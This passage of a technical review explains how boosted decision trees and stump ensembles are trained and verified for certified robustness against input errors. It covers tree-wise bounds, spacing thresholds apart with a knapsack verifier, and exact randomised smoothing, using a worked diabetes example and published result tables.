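With only Trees 1 and 3 in the ensemble, our patient's worst total is +0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, so the prediction can flip. Adding Tree 2 lowers the true worst total to −0.2 and makes the patient robust. However, the tree-wise bound rises from +0.3 to +0.8, because it adds Tree 2's worst leaf value without checking whether the same input can also reach Tree 1's worst leaf. Tree 2 therefore reduces this patient's exact worst-case loss but increases the bound on it. An algorithm that minimises the bound will add such a tree only if the bound falls enough for other patients to compensate, so the conflicts between trees that make the bound loose become rarer.

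The position of the thresholds also affects the gap between the bound and the true worst case. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are black (0) or white (1), and the budget is 0.3. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 at most and a white one can fall to 0.7 at most, so neither can cross a threshold between those values. Almost all the robust model's thresholds lie in that range, whereas most of the ordinary model's are very close to 0 or 1. If a record can reach only one leaf in a tree, that tree adds nothing to the gap.

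The table shows the effect on trees of depth 4. Each entry gives the exact robust test error followed by the certified error from the tree-wise bound, both in per cent.

| Data | Budget | Ordinary boosting | Boosting on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 89.6 / 100 | 3.8 / 4.1 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 90.7 / 96.0 | 1.3 / 1.4 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 8.0 / 8.1 |
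| Speed signs, 30 and 70 | 0.031 | 31.4 / 32.6 | 20.9 / 21.4 |
| cod-rna (genetics) | 0.025 | 41.6 / 47.1 | 21.3 / 21.4 |

(The main text of the paper gives 37.6% as the robust error of the ordinary cod-rna model. The appendix lists that figure as the result of an attack, and 41.6% as the exact value.)

On the digits 2 and 6, 96.2% of the test images are now correctly classified and robust, and the bound certifies all but 0.3 percentage points of them. The cod-rna result is more relevant to medicine than the image results, because the data are tabular and there is no reason to expect their values to cluster at two extremes. The share of cod-rna records that were robust but uncertified fell from 5.5% to 0.1%. On the breast-cancer and diabetes datasets, the trained models' robust and certified errors were identical.

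Test error rose on most of these datasets, from 0.4% to 0.7% on the digits 2 and 6 and from 3.4% to 6.9% on cod-rna. Robust splitting in XGBoost had a robust error of 6.9% on those digits and 24.2% on cod-rna. It did worse than boosting that minimises the bound on all eight two-class datasets in the comparison.

Training on attacked copies also did worse, with a robust error of 15.1% on the digits 2 and 6. For neural networks, training on attacks usually gives better results against attacks than training on a provable bound, because the provable bounds are loose. Andriushchenko and Hein conclude that there is no reason to train on a lower bound if a tight upper bound takes little computation.

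With this method, the robust error can also be estimated closely without a solver. A simple attack pushes randomly selected features to the ends of their ranges and keeps each step that lowers the margin. For the robust digit model, the attack gives a lower limit of 3.8% on the robust error, and the bound gives an upper limit of 4.1%. The attack is much less informative about ordinary models. For an ordinary model on the digits 1 and 5, it found a robust error of only 59.1%, when the true figure was 90.7%.

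For stumps, the exact worst-case loss can also be computed, so training on the bound can be compared with training on the exact loss. Training on the bound gave lower robust error on four of the six non-medical two-class datasets, and training on the exact loss did so on the other two. Most of the differences were under one percentage point, but on one pair of traffic signs the robust error was 6.7% with the exact loss and 8.9% with the bound. Training on the bound was about four times faster on average.

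The bound is less tight for very deep trees. For all ten digits, with trees of up to 30 levels, the exact robust error was 12.5% and the certified error 15.8%. For ten types of clothing, the figures were 23.2% and 25.9%. The larger number of classes may also have widened the gap between the two errors. To certify an image, the verifier compares the predicted class with each of the other nine, and each comparison involves the trees of both classes. Training fits one ensemble per class and considers the worst change for each ensemble separately, which loosens the bound further.

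### Later methods built on the bound

Wang and colleagues extended the training method to L1 and other budgets. Under an L1 budget, crossing a threshold high in the tree uses part of the budget, so each record reaches a node with its own remaining amount. For the earlier trees, they again add up the worst reachable leaves. With 40 stumps on the digits 2 and 6 and an L1 budget of 1, the robust error was 33.5%, compared with 44.2% for a model trained against L∞ changes, but the test error roughly doubled, from 3.9% to 7.7%.

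Other work uses a similar bound for the opposite purpose. Algorithmic recourse means that somebody can reverse an unfavourable decision with a change within the budget, so a flip is now desirable. *Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi, 2025) trains boosted trees to make such changes possible. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method, too, adds up the worst reachable leaves of the earlier trees. It proves that such a sum can never certify recourse for a rejected person, because changing nothing is always within the budget and leaves the score negative. CERBO instead commits each person to one reachable region per tree and requires later regions to overlap the earlier ones. If a positive total qualified our patient for a treatment programme, and BMI could rise past 30, CERBO would commit to a glucose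 above 126 (+0.6), accept −0.5 from Tree 2 and add +0.3 for BMI. The total of +0.4 proves that the change works. On a credit dataset, the share of people who were either accepted or could be accepted after a change within the budget rose from 90% to 99% at equal accuracy. The certifier also runs on existing XGBoost and LightGBM models, in about 8 milliseconds per person.

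## Spacing thresholds apart so that verification takes linear time

Training on the tree-wise bound makes conflicts between trees rarer, but those that remain can leave the bound loose. A stricter approach prevents conflicts by keeping the thresholds of different trees far enough apart during training that no small change to a feature can affect two trees at once. The tree-wise bound is then exact for every record. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2025), by Calzavara and colleagues, develops this idea for boosted trees.

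Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, first tried it on forests in which every tree casts one vote. A forest of 101 trees gives the wrong answer if 51 vote wrongly. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change that makes it vote wrongly. It then sorts these changes by size and combines the 51 smallest. This takes little longer than one pass through the trees, whichever norm the budget uses. To train a forest with spaced thresholds, they started from an ordinary random forest, picked the trees with the fewest conflicts and moved clashing thresholds apart by random amounts. At the largest budgets, this lowered accuracy from 98% to 88% on a malware dataset and from 94% to 85% on web spam.

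### Why the gap must exceed 2ε

An ensemble is large-spread for a budget ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

A recorded value x can move anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, an interval of width 2ε. It can cross a threshold only if the threshold lies in that interval, and two thresholds more than 2ε apart can't both lie in it. So for each feature, a change within the budget can cross the thresholds of at most one tree.

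In the worked ensemble, Tree 1 splits glucose at 126, and glucose may be off by 5 mg/dL. No other tree may have a glucose threshold from 116 to 136, which rules out Tree 2's split at 121. If Tree 2 splits at 115 instead, an error of 5 mg/dL can cross its threshold only for readings between 110 and 120. The same error can cross Tree 1's threshold only for readings between 121 and 131, so no patient's reading can be affected at both. For our patient, Tree 2 now always gives −0.5, so the tree-wise bound drops to the true worst total of −0.2.

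Spacing the thresholds makes the bound exact, but the patient's prediction may still not be robust. If training found no useful replacement for the split at 121 and left Tree 2 out, the bound would still be exact and would show that the prediction can flip.

### One pass through the trees for L∞

In deeper trees, reaching a leaf may require changes to several features, but the argument still works. For each tree, the smallest change that leads to the worst leaf within the patient's reach moves a feature only where it must cross one of that tree's thresholds. No other tree has a threshold on that feature within reach, so the change doesn't affect any other tree's path. The changes for different trees therefore involve different features, and a single altered record can combine them all. Under an L∞ budget, the combined change is only as large as its largest part, so it stays within ε.

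The verifier therefore only has to compute the tree-wise bound. It can update the distance to the current box as it moves down each tree, so it visits each node once and takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Spacing guarantees that the bound is exact for every record, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein's training makes it accurate for most.

### Sharing a budget between trees

L1 and L0 budgets limit a total, so the verifier also has to determine which trees an attacker would use the budget on. Calzavara and colleagues define a leaf's adversarial gain as how far it moves the total score towards the wrong class, compared with the leaf that the unaltered record reaches. A leaf that uses more of the budget to reach may also have a larger gain.

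The two-feature tree from the first section, whose root tests x₁ ≤ 10, gives a score of 0.2 to the record (9.1, 0.1), which belongs to the negative class. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the score to 0.3, a gain of 0.1. Adding 5 to the second raises it to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. The better choice for an attacker depends on how much the rest of the budget could raise the scores of the other trees. The voting forests avoid this difficulty because every vote counts equally, so the smallest changes are always best.

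Choosing the leaves is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The items are the reachable leaves. A leaf's value is its gain G, its weight is the cost c of reaching it, and the verifier may pick at most one leaf per tree. Let M(i, q) be the highest total gain that the first i trees allow for a cost of at most q. Then M(0, q) = 0, and

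M(i, q) = max { M(i−1, q), max over j of [ M(i−1, q − cᵢⱼ) + Gᵢⱼ ] },

where j runs over the leaves of tree i that cost at most q. The first option leaves tree i alone, and the second spends part of the budget on it. The verifier fills in a table row by row, one row per tree. The spacing makes this valid, because a change aimed at one tree never disturbs the paths through earlier trees.

Under an L0 budget, a feature's value may change by any amount, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough. The definition therefore allows each feature to appear in only one tree.

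To see the table at work, keep Trees 1 and 3 and replace Tree 2 with a deeper tree, Tree 4. It gives −1.0 if diastolic blood pressure is at most 90. Above 90, it gives −0.5 if insulin is at most 200 and +1.0 if insulin is higher. Our patient has a blood pressure of 80 and an insulin level of 100, so the score is −0.6 − 0.3 − 1.0 = −1.9. The possible gains are:

- 1.2 for changing glucose (Tree 1)
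- 0.6 for changing BMI (Tree 3)
- 0.5 for changing blood pressure, or 2.0 for changing both blood pressure and insulin (Tree 4)

| Trees considered | No values wrong | Up to 1 wrong | Up to 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trees 1 and 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Trees 1, 3 and 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The last entry is the highest of three options: using neither change on Tree 4 (1.8), using one (1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7) or using both (2.0). With one wrong value, the worst total is −1.9 + 1.2 = −0.7, so the prediction holds, but two wrong values can raise the total to −1.9 + 2.0 = +0.1, which flips the prediction.

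A simpler method that picks the largest single gains would select glucose and BMI, reach a total of −0.1 and incorrectly certify this patient against two wrong values. The tree-wise bound is also simpler, but it is too cautious because it lets every tree use the whole budget. For one wrong value it gives −1.9 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = +0.4, so it can't certify the patient.

For L1, the costs are distances, which are rarely whole numbers. The verifier multiplies them by a power of ten to get whole numbers, and the table has a column for each whole number from 0 to the scaled budget. At three decimal places, a budget of 5.4 needs 5,401 columns. To save time, the verifier can keep fewer decimals, rounding the costs down and the budget up so that verification stays sound. For other norms, such as L2, it adds up powers of the distances in the same way.

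The spacing condition matters more for these budgets than for L∞. On an ordinary ensemble, the L∞ check is no longer exact but is still sound, while the knapsack check is unsound. If two trees both split glucose at 126, one wrong reading crosses both thresholds, but the table counts two changes. The check therefore overestimates how many changes an attack needs and could certify a vulnerable patient. Anyone using the method should confirm the spacing first, which only requires sorting the thresholds on each feature.

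### Why L1 remains hard

The knapsack table is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its size depends on how large the numbers are as well as on the size of the ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues prove that L1 verification is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles.

Their proof starts from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. For example, 3, 5 and 6 can make 8 but not 10. Each number s becomes a stump on its own feature, which adds s to the score once the feature exceeds s. The prediction flips once the score reaches the target, so the numbers whose stumps are triggered must add up to at least the target. The L1 budget also equals the target. The record starts just above zero on every feature, but these head starts add up to less than 1, so the sum cannot exceed the target by a whole unit. A flip is therefore possible exactly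 when some of the numbers add up to the target. No two stumps share a feature, so the spacing condition already holds and does not make the problem easier.

The paper states the same result for L0, but the proof fails in that case. The proof turns each number s into a tree with s levels, so a number with only 30 digits would need a tree far too large to build. The knapsack table also contradicts the claim. An L0 budget never needs to exceed the number of features, so the table has at most one column per feature, plus one for zero, and the running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. L0 verification of large-spread ensembles is therefore fast in theory as well as in practice.

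### Blacklisting thresholds in LightGBM

To train large-spread ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM to keep a blacklist of thresholds. Once a tree splits a feature at some threshold, no later tree can split that feature within 2ε of that threshold. The rest of the boosting procedure stays the same.

Because the trees are still trained in sequence, later trees can partly compensate for the thresholds they can't use. The 2023 method moved thresholds after training, so no later tree could compensate for the changes.

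Thresholds used in earlier trees limit the choices for later ones. If Tree 1 splits glucose at 126, a later tree whose best split is at 121 must use a threshold outside the barred range or another feature. A deep tree may split on glucose several times, and each split bars another range. If no permitted split is left, training stops early.

### Accuracy, robustness and speed

Calzavara and colleagues compared ordinary and large-spread LightGBM models on three datasets: T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), the handwritten digits 2 and 6, and web spam. They allowed up to 500 trees and tuned both kinds of model for accuracy alone. They computed the exact robustness (100% minus the robust test error) of the large-spread models with their verifier, CARVE-GBM. They verified the ordinary models with Silva under L∞ and an integer program under L0 and L1, with a limit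 of ten seconds per record. If the verifier didn't finish some records, the model's robustness is known only as a range.

The table shows the largest budget they tried in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and norm, with all results in per cent.

| Data | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 47 to 89 | 88 |
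| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 97 | 96 | 72 | 66 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L∞, 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 75 to 95 | 97 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L0, 3 | 99 | 99 | 23 to 65 | 96 |
| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | 99 | 99 | 61 to 97 | 96 |
| Web spam | L0, 3 | 99 | 96 | unknown | 79 |
| Web spam | L1, 0.004 | 99 | 96 | unknown | 89 |

Under L∞, spacing did not lower accuracy on any dataset at any budget, to the nearest percentage point. Under L0 and L1, it lowered accuracy by at most three points. The boosted models also did much better than the voting forests of 2023. On web spam, with 101 trees and an L∞ budget of 0.0006, the boosted model had 97% accuracy and 96% robustness, compared with 85% and 82% for the voting forest.

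On web spam, the large-spread model's robustness under L∞ is exactly 96%, while the ordinary model's is somewhere between 61% and 97%, so the ordinary model might be slightly more robust. On the digits, the large-spread model is certainly more robust, since its 97% is above the ordinary model's upper limit of 95%. The gain under L0 is much larger, probably because each pixel can influence only one tree. On Fashion-MNIST under L1, the large-spread model is less robust, at 66% compared with 72% for the ordinary model. Calzavara and colleagues say such cases occur when the most accurate large-spread model is much smaller than the ordinary one.

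To compare speeds, Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same size as the large-spread ones and verified 500 test records. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.015, CARVE-GBM took 4 seconds and Silva took 3,448. On web spam with ε = 0.0008, the times were 4 and 2,142 seconds. For L0 budgets on web spam, CARVE-GBM took 2 seconds and the integer program took 902. Silva was as fast or faster on the digits, taking 1 second at the smallest budget while CARVE-GBM took 13. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

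These comparisons change both the model and the verifier. Silva's first step adds up each tree's extreme reachable scores, which on a large-spread ensemble would be enough to certify every robust record. Most of the speed-up under L∞ therefore comes from the spacing, and other verifiers could probably benefit from it too. The experiments also leave out Veritas and merging, so they don't show how much faster CARVE-GBM is than the best tools for ordinary models. But those tools can still get stuck on individual records, whereas the linear-time check can't.

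Fast verification would also let a hospital measure the robustness of every candidate model while tuning. Calzavara and colleagues suggest this but did not do it, because verifying the ordinary models would have been too slow to be practical.

### Spam accounts and links on Twitter

Two further datasets are closer in shape to clinical tables. One describes Twitter accounts with 15 features, and the other describes links posted on Twitter with 25. The task in both is to detect spam. Calzavara and colleagues verified three properties that limit how far the score can move, whether or not the prediction flips:

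- Stability: if one chosen feature takes any value, the score moves by at most 8.
- Maximum score decrease: if any one of the features that a spammer can cheaply alter takes any value, the score falls by at most 3.9.
- Small neighbourhood: if every feature moves by up to 0.1 standard deviations for accounts, or 1.5 for links, the score moves by at most 5 or 15 respectively.

All the test records satisfied all three properties, and each check of a whole test set took 1 to 12 seconds. Accuracy was at most two points below that of the best ordinary model.

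The limits are very loose, though. LightGBM's score is on the log-odds scale, where a change of 8 can take the predicted probability of spam from 2% to 98%. A model could satisfy the stability property and still flip its prediction because of one wrong value.

The way they enforced the spacing is more useful for medicine. For stability, thresholds have to be spaced apart only on the one feature that can change. For the small-neighbourhood property, they measured gaps in standard deviations, so each feature had its own scale. Thresholds on the link data had to be more than three standard deviations apart, yet the model matched the ordinary one's accuracy of 99%. The best large-spread model on these data at first detected spam poorly, so they also tuned the weight of the spam records in training, up to double. A hospital predicting a rare outcome might need to do the same.

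### Clinical tables with few features

None of these experiments used clinical data, where a table may have only a few columns and plausible errors may be large. Both conditions make the spacing harder to achieve.

Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and n trees split on the same one. Taking one threshold from each tree and sorting them gives n − 1 gaps, each wider than 2ε, which must all fit between 0 and 1. Therefore

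(n − 1) · 2ε < 1.

For ε = 0.05, n − 1 must be below 10, so at most 10 trees can split on the feature. For ε = 0.3, n − 1 must be below 1.67, so at most 2 can.

Multiplying by the number of features gives the number of slots, where a slot is one tree's use of one feature. The table compares the largest L∞ budgets in the experiments with a clinical dataset of eight features. The image and web-spam features are also assumed to run from 0 to 1.

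| Data | Features | ε | Trees per feature | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.015 | 34 | 26,656 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 0.03 | 17 | 13,328 |
| Web spam | 254 | 0.0008 | 625 | 158,750 |
| Clinical table | 8 | 0.05 | 10 | 80 |
| Clinical table | 8 | 0.3 | 2 | 16 |

Spacing did not reduce accuracy under L∞, as expected with thousands of slots available. Eighty slots are enough for 80 stumps, or for 20 trees that use four features each. Sixteen slots allow 16 stumps or four such trees, and an L0 budget leaves only eight slots. At ε = 0.3, a large-spread model can't be as big as the 20-tree diabetes model that Chen and colleagues verified, because 20 trees need at least 20 slots.

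In practice, the limits are tighter because useful thresholds cluster. If glucose runs from 50 to 200 mg/dL, thresholds in different trees must be more than 15 mg/dL apart at ε = 0.05. At most three trees can then split between 100 and 140, the range around the usual diagnostic cut-off of 126. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from their ordinary random forests broke the spacing rule, because the trees reused the same important features, often with the same thresholds. Their large-spread malware models relied less on a few informative numerical features and more on categorical ones, which helps to explain the drop in accuracy. A diabetes model that ran out of glucose thresholds would also have to rely on weaker predictors.

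Exempting reliable features from the blacklist would help. If the hospital trusts the recorded age and sex, for example, every tree can use them freely. Yes-or-no items also need an exemption, because they have only one useful threshold and the blacklist would limit it to a single tree. For L∞ budgets, this exemption is harmless if the threshold is at 0.5 and ε is below 0.5, since no allowed change can then move a value across the threshold.

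A hospital with a small table may not need spacing, which restricts the model most and saves the least time on tables of that size. Exact verification of the 20-tree diabetes model is already fast, and boosting on the bound left no gap between robust and certified error on the two small medical datasets.

Spacing thresholds apart suits wide tables better. An intensive-care table with 200 numerical columns would have 2,000 slots at ε = 0.05, enough for 200 trees that use ten features each. Exact verification of an ordinary ensemble of that size can be slow, so a linear-time guarantee would be more useful. Nobody has yet measured how much the spacing would reduce accuracy on such data. The reviewers of the 2025 paper also pointed out that all its experiments have only two classes. In a five-level triage model, the ensembles for the five levels would have to share the same 2,000 slots.

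## Averaging stump predictions over random noise, computed exactly

Exact verification under an L1 budget is NP-hard even for stumps with well-spaced thresholds. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using a different model, which adds random noise to a patient's record many times, runs the original ensemble on every noisy copy and returns the most common prediction. If the ensemble predicts "no diabetes" for 95% of the copies, a small change to the record can't change the most common prediction.

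In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) averaged predictions over random noise to certify image classifiers that were too large for other methods. This works for any model but normally requires sampling. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) showed that an exact calculation can replace the sampling for stumps.

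### From a majority to a safe radius

Suppose the noise on each feature is independent and uniform between −λ and λ. Let p be the probability that the ensemble gives the majority class for a noisy copy. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change with an L1 size below

R = 2λ(p − ½).

With λ = 2 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 1.6.

To see why, consider a single feature, whose noisy values fill an interval of width 2λ. If the recorded value moves by δ, the interval moves too, so a fraction δ/(2λ) of the noisy values drops out at one end and the same fraction enters at the other. In the worst case, every value that drops out gave the majority class and every new one gives the other class, so p falls by at most δ/(2λ). With several features, we can change them one at a time and add up the decreases in p. The majority class therefore stays the same under any change whose L1 size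 is less than 2λ(p − ½). *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) credits this result to Lee and colleagues.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p) in the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because any larger change flips the smoothed prediction of some model with the same p.

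### Why sampling gives only a probable guarantee

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so the software estimates it from copies of the input with random noise added. The estimate may be too high by chance, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that using it directly may overstate the radius. The standard remedy is to use a lower confidence bound on p, usually with a 0.1% chance of error. A hospital that certified 10,000 patients this way should expect up to ten invalid certificates.

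Sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection. Sampling limits the radius too. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the lower confidence bound on p is 0.99993, so the Gaussian radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification for neural networks by replacing most of the sampling with an analytic approximation, which stumps do not need.

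### The exact calculation for two features

Horváth and colleagues group the stumps by feature, as Andriushchenko and Hein do for L∞ budgets. The noise is independent across features, so the features' contributions to the score are independent too, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

For the patient with a glucose of 124 and a BMI of 25, setting λ = 10 gives noisy glucose values from 74 to 174 and noisy BMI values from 15 to 35. One unit of λ is again 5 mg/dL of glucose or 1 BMI point. Each cell in the table gives the ensemble's total score and its probability.

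| Glucose (probability) | BMI up to 30 (0.75) | BMI above 30 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 121 (0.47) | −0.4 (0.3525) | +0.2 (0.1175) |
| above 121, up to 126 (0.05) | −1.4 (0.0375) | −0.8 (0.0125) |
| above 126 (0.48) | −0.2 (0.3600) | +0.4 (0.1200) |

The negative totals have a combined probability of 0.7625, so the smoothed model predicts "no diabetes" and R = 20 × 0.2625 = 5.25. The prediction would hold even if glucose were wrong by 10 mg/dL (2 units) and BMI by 3 at the same time.

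The radius is slightly conservative because the formula uses only p, not the positions of the thresholds. The smoothed prediction flips when BMI rises by about 5.5. The original ensemble flips at an L1 distance of 5.4, so smoothing makes almost no difference for this patient.

A full table soon becomes too large as features are added, since thirty features with two intervals each have about a billion combinations. Horváth and colleagues therefore round every leaf value to a grid, typically with 100 steps, so that many combinations share the same total. Their dynamic program adds one feature at a time and stores only the probability of each possible total. With thirty stumps, there are at most 3,001 possible totals. The proof still holds after rounding because the deployed model uses the same rounded leaf values.

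For the handwritten digits 2 and 6, certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds. With Gaussian noise, exact calculation also gave larger radii than sampling. On the digits 1 and 5, with σ = 0.5, the average certified L2 radius was 2.16, compared with 1.63 from 100,000 samples. At a radius of 2, the exact method certified 65% of the images as correct and robust, while sampling certified none. With uniform noise the two methods were almost equal, because the L1 radius is much less sensitive than the L2 radius to small errors in p when p is close to 1.

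### Joint certificates for numbers and categories

Clinical tables mix numerical values with categorical variables such as sex, smoking status or type of admission. Adding a little noise to a categorical variable makes no sense, so Horváth and colleagues leave these variables unaltered and give each one a stump with a separate score for every possible value. The joint certificate then holds even if up to r₀ categorical variables are wrong and the numerical values change by less than R.

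The verifier finds the worst effect of r₀ wrong categories with an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' L0 check for stumps. It then shifts the distribution of totals by that amount and recomputes p and R. This is exact because each category affects only its own stump.

Suppose our ensemble also adds 0.1 for a family history of diabetes and subtracts 0.3 for none, and the patient's record shows none. All six totals in the table fall by 0.3, which leaves only one positive. The probability p rises to 0.88 and R to 7.6. If the entry may be wrong, the verifier shifts the totals up by 0.4, which lowers p to 0.7625 and R to 5.25. So even if the family history is wrong, no change to glucose and BMI with an L1 size below 5.25 can flip the prediction.

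Horváth and colleagues tested joint certificates on two non-medical tables. The task in Adult is to predict income from six numerical and eight categorical features. The task in Credit is to predict loan defaults from seven numerical and thirteen categorical features. The results below are balanced certified accuracies, meaning the percentage of records in each class that are certified as correct and robust, averaged over the two classes. The L2 radius is in standard deviations.

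| Data | Features used | Wrong categories | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Numerical | – | 74.9 | 42.4 | 14.5 |
| Adult | Both | 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| Adult | Both | 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 |
| Credit | Numerical | – | 56.1 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| Credit | Both | 0 | 74.1 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| Credit | Both | 1 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 37.1 |

Using the categories makes the models much more robust to numerical errors, but one wrong category greatly reduces their accuracy. Many of these results are below the 50% that a model giving everyone the same answer would score at every radius. The Credit figures also come from a favourable split of the data. Over five other splits, the balanced accuracy with both kinds of feature and no errors averaged 65%, compared with 74% here.

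### Training for noise

Smoothing an ordinarily trained stump ensemble can fail badly. On images of the digits 2 and 6, such an ensemble gave the same answer for every image once noise was added. Its average certified radius was often the largest in the comparison because a constant prediction never flips. A large average radius alone is therefore not evidence of a good model.

Horváth and colleagues instead train each stump on the whole noise distribution. Each training record counts toward each side of a threshold in proportion to the share of its noisy copies that fall there. Of the six patients from earlier sections, the three without diabetes have glucose readings of 100, 106 and 122 mg/dL, and the three with diabetes have readings of 125, 128 and 140. With uniform noise of up to 10 mg/dL in either direction and a threshold of 115, the patient at 122 counts as 0.15 of a patient on the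 left and 0.85 on the right. The left side then holds 2.1 patients without diabetes and none with diabetes, while the right holds 0.9 without and 3 with. The leaf values are the shares of patients with diabetes, 0 on the left and 0.77 on the right. This threshold separates the classes best by the entropy measure Horváth and colleagues use, and is very close to the 115.5 that boosting on the worst-case loss selected.

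The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train one such stump per feature independently and discard the uninformative ones. Two boosting procedures train ensembles directly for certified robustness at a chosen radius.

RobTreeBoost adapts gradient boosting by measuring the error at a percentile of the noisy totals and fitting the next stump to reduce it. Certifying our patient for an L1 radius of 6 with λ = 10 would need p to be at least 0.8, so the relevant percentile is the 80th. It is +0.2, which is on the wrong side of zero. Ordinary boosting would use the patient's score of −1.4, which is correct, and so give the patient little weight.

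RobAdaBoost trains a series of whole stump ensembles, 20 in the experiments, and gives more weight to the records that the latest ensemble fails to certify. The smoothed ensembles then take a weighted vote. To certify a vote, the verifier sorts the ensembles that give the correct class by radius, largest first, and adds up their weights until the sum exceeds half the total weight of all the ensembles. The radius of the last ensemble added is the certified radius. If three ensembles that give the correct class have radii of 3, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the vote is safe up to a radius of 2. Whole ensembles are necessary because a single stump is rarely reliable enough under noise to be certified.

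### Comparison with earlier tree methods

The main comparison is with the L1 and L2 training methods of Wang and colleagues. Each entry gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy (100% minus the certified error), both in per cent.

| Data | Budget | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed, independent stumps | Smoothed, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals and sneakers | L1, 0.5 | 87.6 / 67.8 | 85.8 / 83.3 | 87.2 / 84.2 |
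| Digits 1 and 5 | L1, 1.0 | 95.5 / 83.8 | 96.6 / 94.1 | 99.3 / 98.1 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L1, 1.0 | 92.3 / 66.5 | 96.3 / 93.9 | 96.6 / 94.1 |
| Sandals and sneakers | L2, 0.4 | 75.5 / 51.5 | 86.8 / 81.2 | 91.0 / 84.5 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | L2, 0.8 | 95.6 / 63.4 | 95.8 / 91.6 | 99.2 / 96.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L2, 0.8 | 86.3 / 23.0 | 96.3 / 89.6 | 96.3 / 89.6 |

Smoothing has the higher certified accuracy in every row, and most of the gain comes without boosting. On the digits, the boosted models are also at least as accurate as ordinary training, which reached 99.1% and 96.0%. On the shoes they are four to eight points less accurate. (The next section covers the medical datasets in this comparison.)

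The L1 gains come from more robust models, not a tighter verifier. Wang and colleagues computed their L1 results with an integer program, so those figures are already exact for their models. The smoothed models are also larger, with more than 500 stumps for the digits 2 and 6 compared with 40 in Wang and colleagues' model, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of smoothing.

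### The certified model is a different model

A certificate from smoothing applies only to the smoothed model, so a hospital that certified that model but kept using the original would have no guarantee for the predictions it used.

The smoothed model and the original ensemble can disagree even on an unaltered record. The patient with a glucose of 124 and a BMI of 31 scores −0.8 in the original ensemble, which therefore predicts no diabetes. With λ = 10, 52% of the noisy copies have a positive total, so the smoothed model predicts diabetes. The original prediction depends on glucose being between 121 and 126, and few noisy copies fall in that range.

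Training can make the two models differ much more. On the digits 2 and 6 with λ = 2, every threshold was below −1 or above 1.9, although all pixels lie between 0 and 1. Without noise, the ensemble would therefore give every image the same answer. Noise can raise a white pixel to 3 but a black one only to 2, so a threshold at 2 still separates them, with white pixels crossing it a quarter of the time and black ones never. Such a model can be accurate and robust, but a doctor would find its thresholds hard to interpret because they no longer look like clinical cut-offs.

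### Norms and deeper trees

Smoothing works best for budgets that limit the total change. An L1 radius can't exceed λ, so a large radius needs at least as much noise on every feature. For L∞ budgets, which let every feature change at once, the certificates weaken as features are added. An L1 radius of 5.25 covers simultaneous changes of 2.6 units each with two features, but only 0.66 with eight. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that when there are many features, no choice of noise avoids this weakness if the certificate uses only the class probabilities. For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein's method avoids it by verifying L∞ budgets exactly.

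The exact calculation extends to deeper trees only if no two trees share a feature. Each tree's score is then independent of the others, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the intervals on its path. If trees share features, the verifier would again have to consider overlapping combinations of leaves. Large-spread ensembles must also have no features shared between trees for L0 budgets.

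Horváth and colleagues think this matters little, because Wang and colleagues had reported worse results for trees than for stumps. That evidence is weak, because the tree ensembles had only five trees each and were trained on a subset of the images. When Wang and colleagues compared 20 trees with 20 stumps, both trained against L∞ changes, the trees had slightly lower certified L1 errors on two of the three image datasets.

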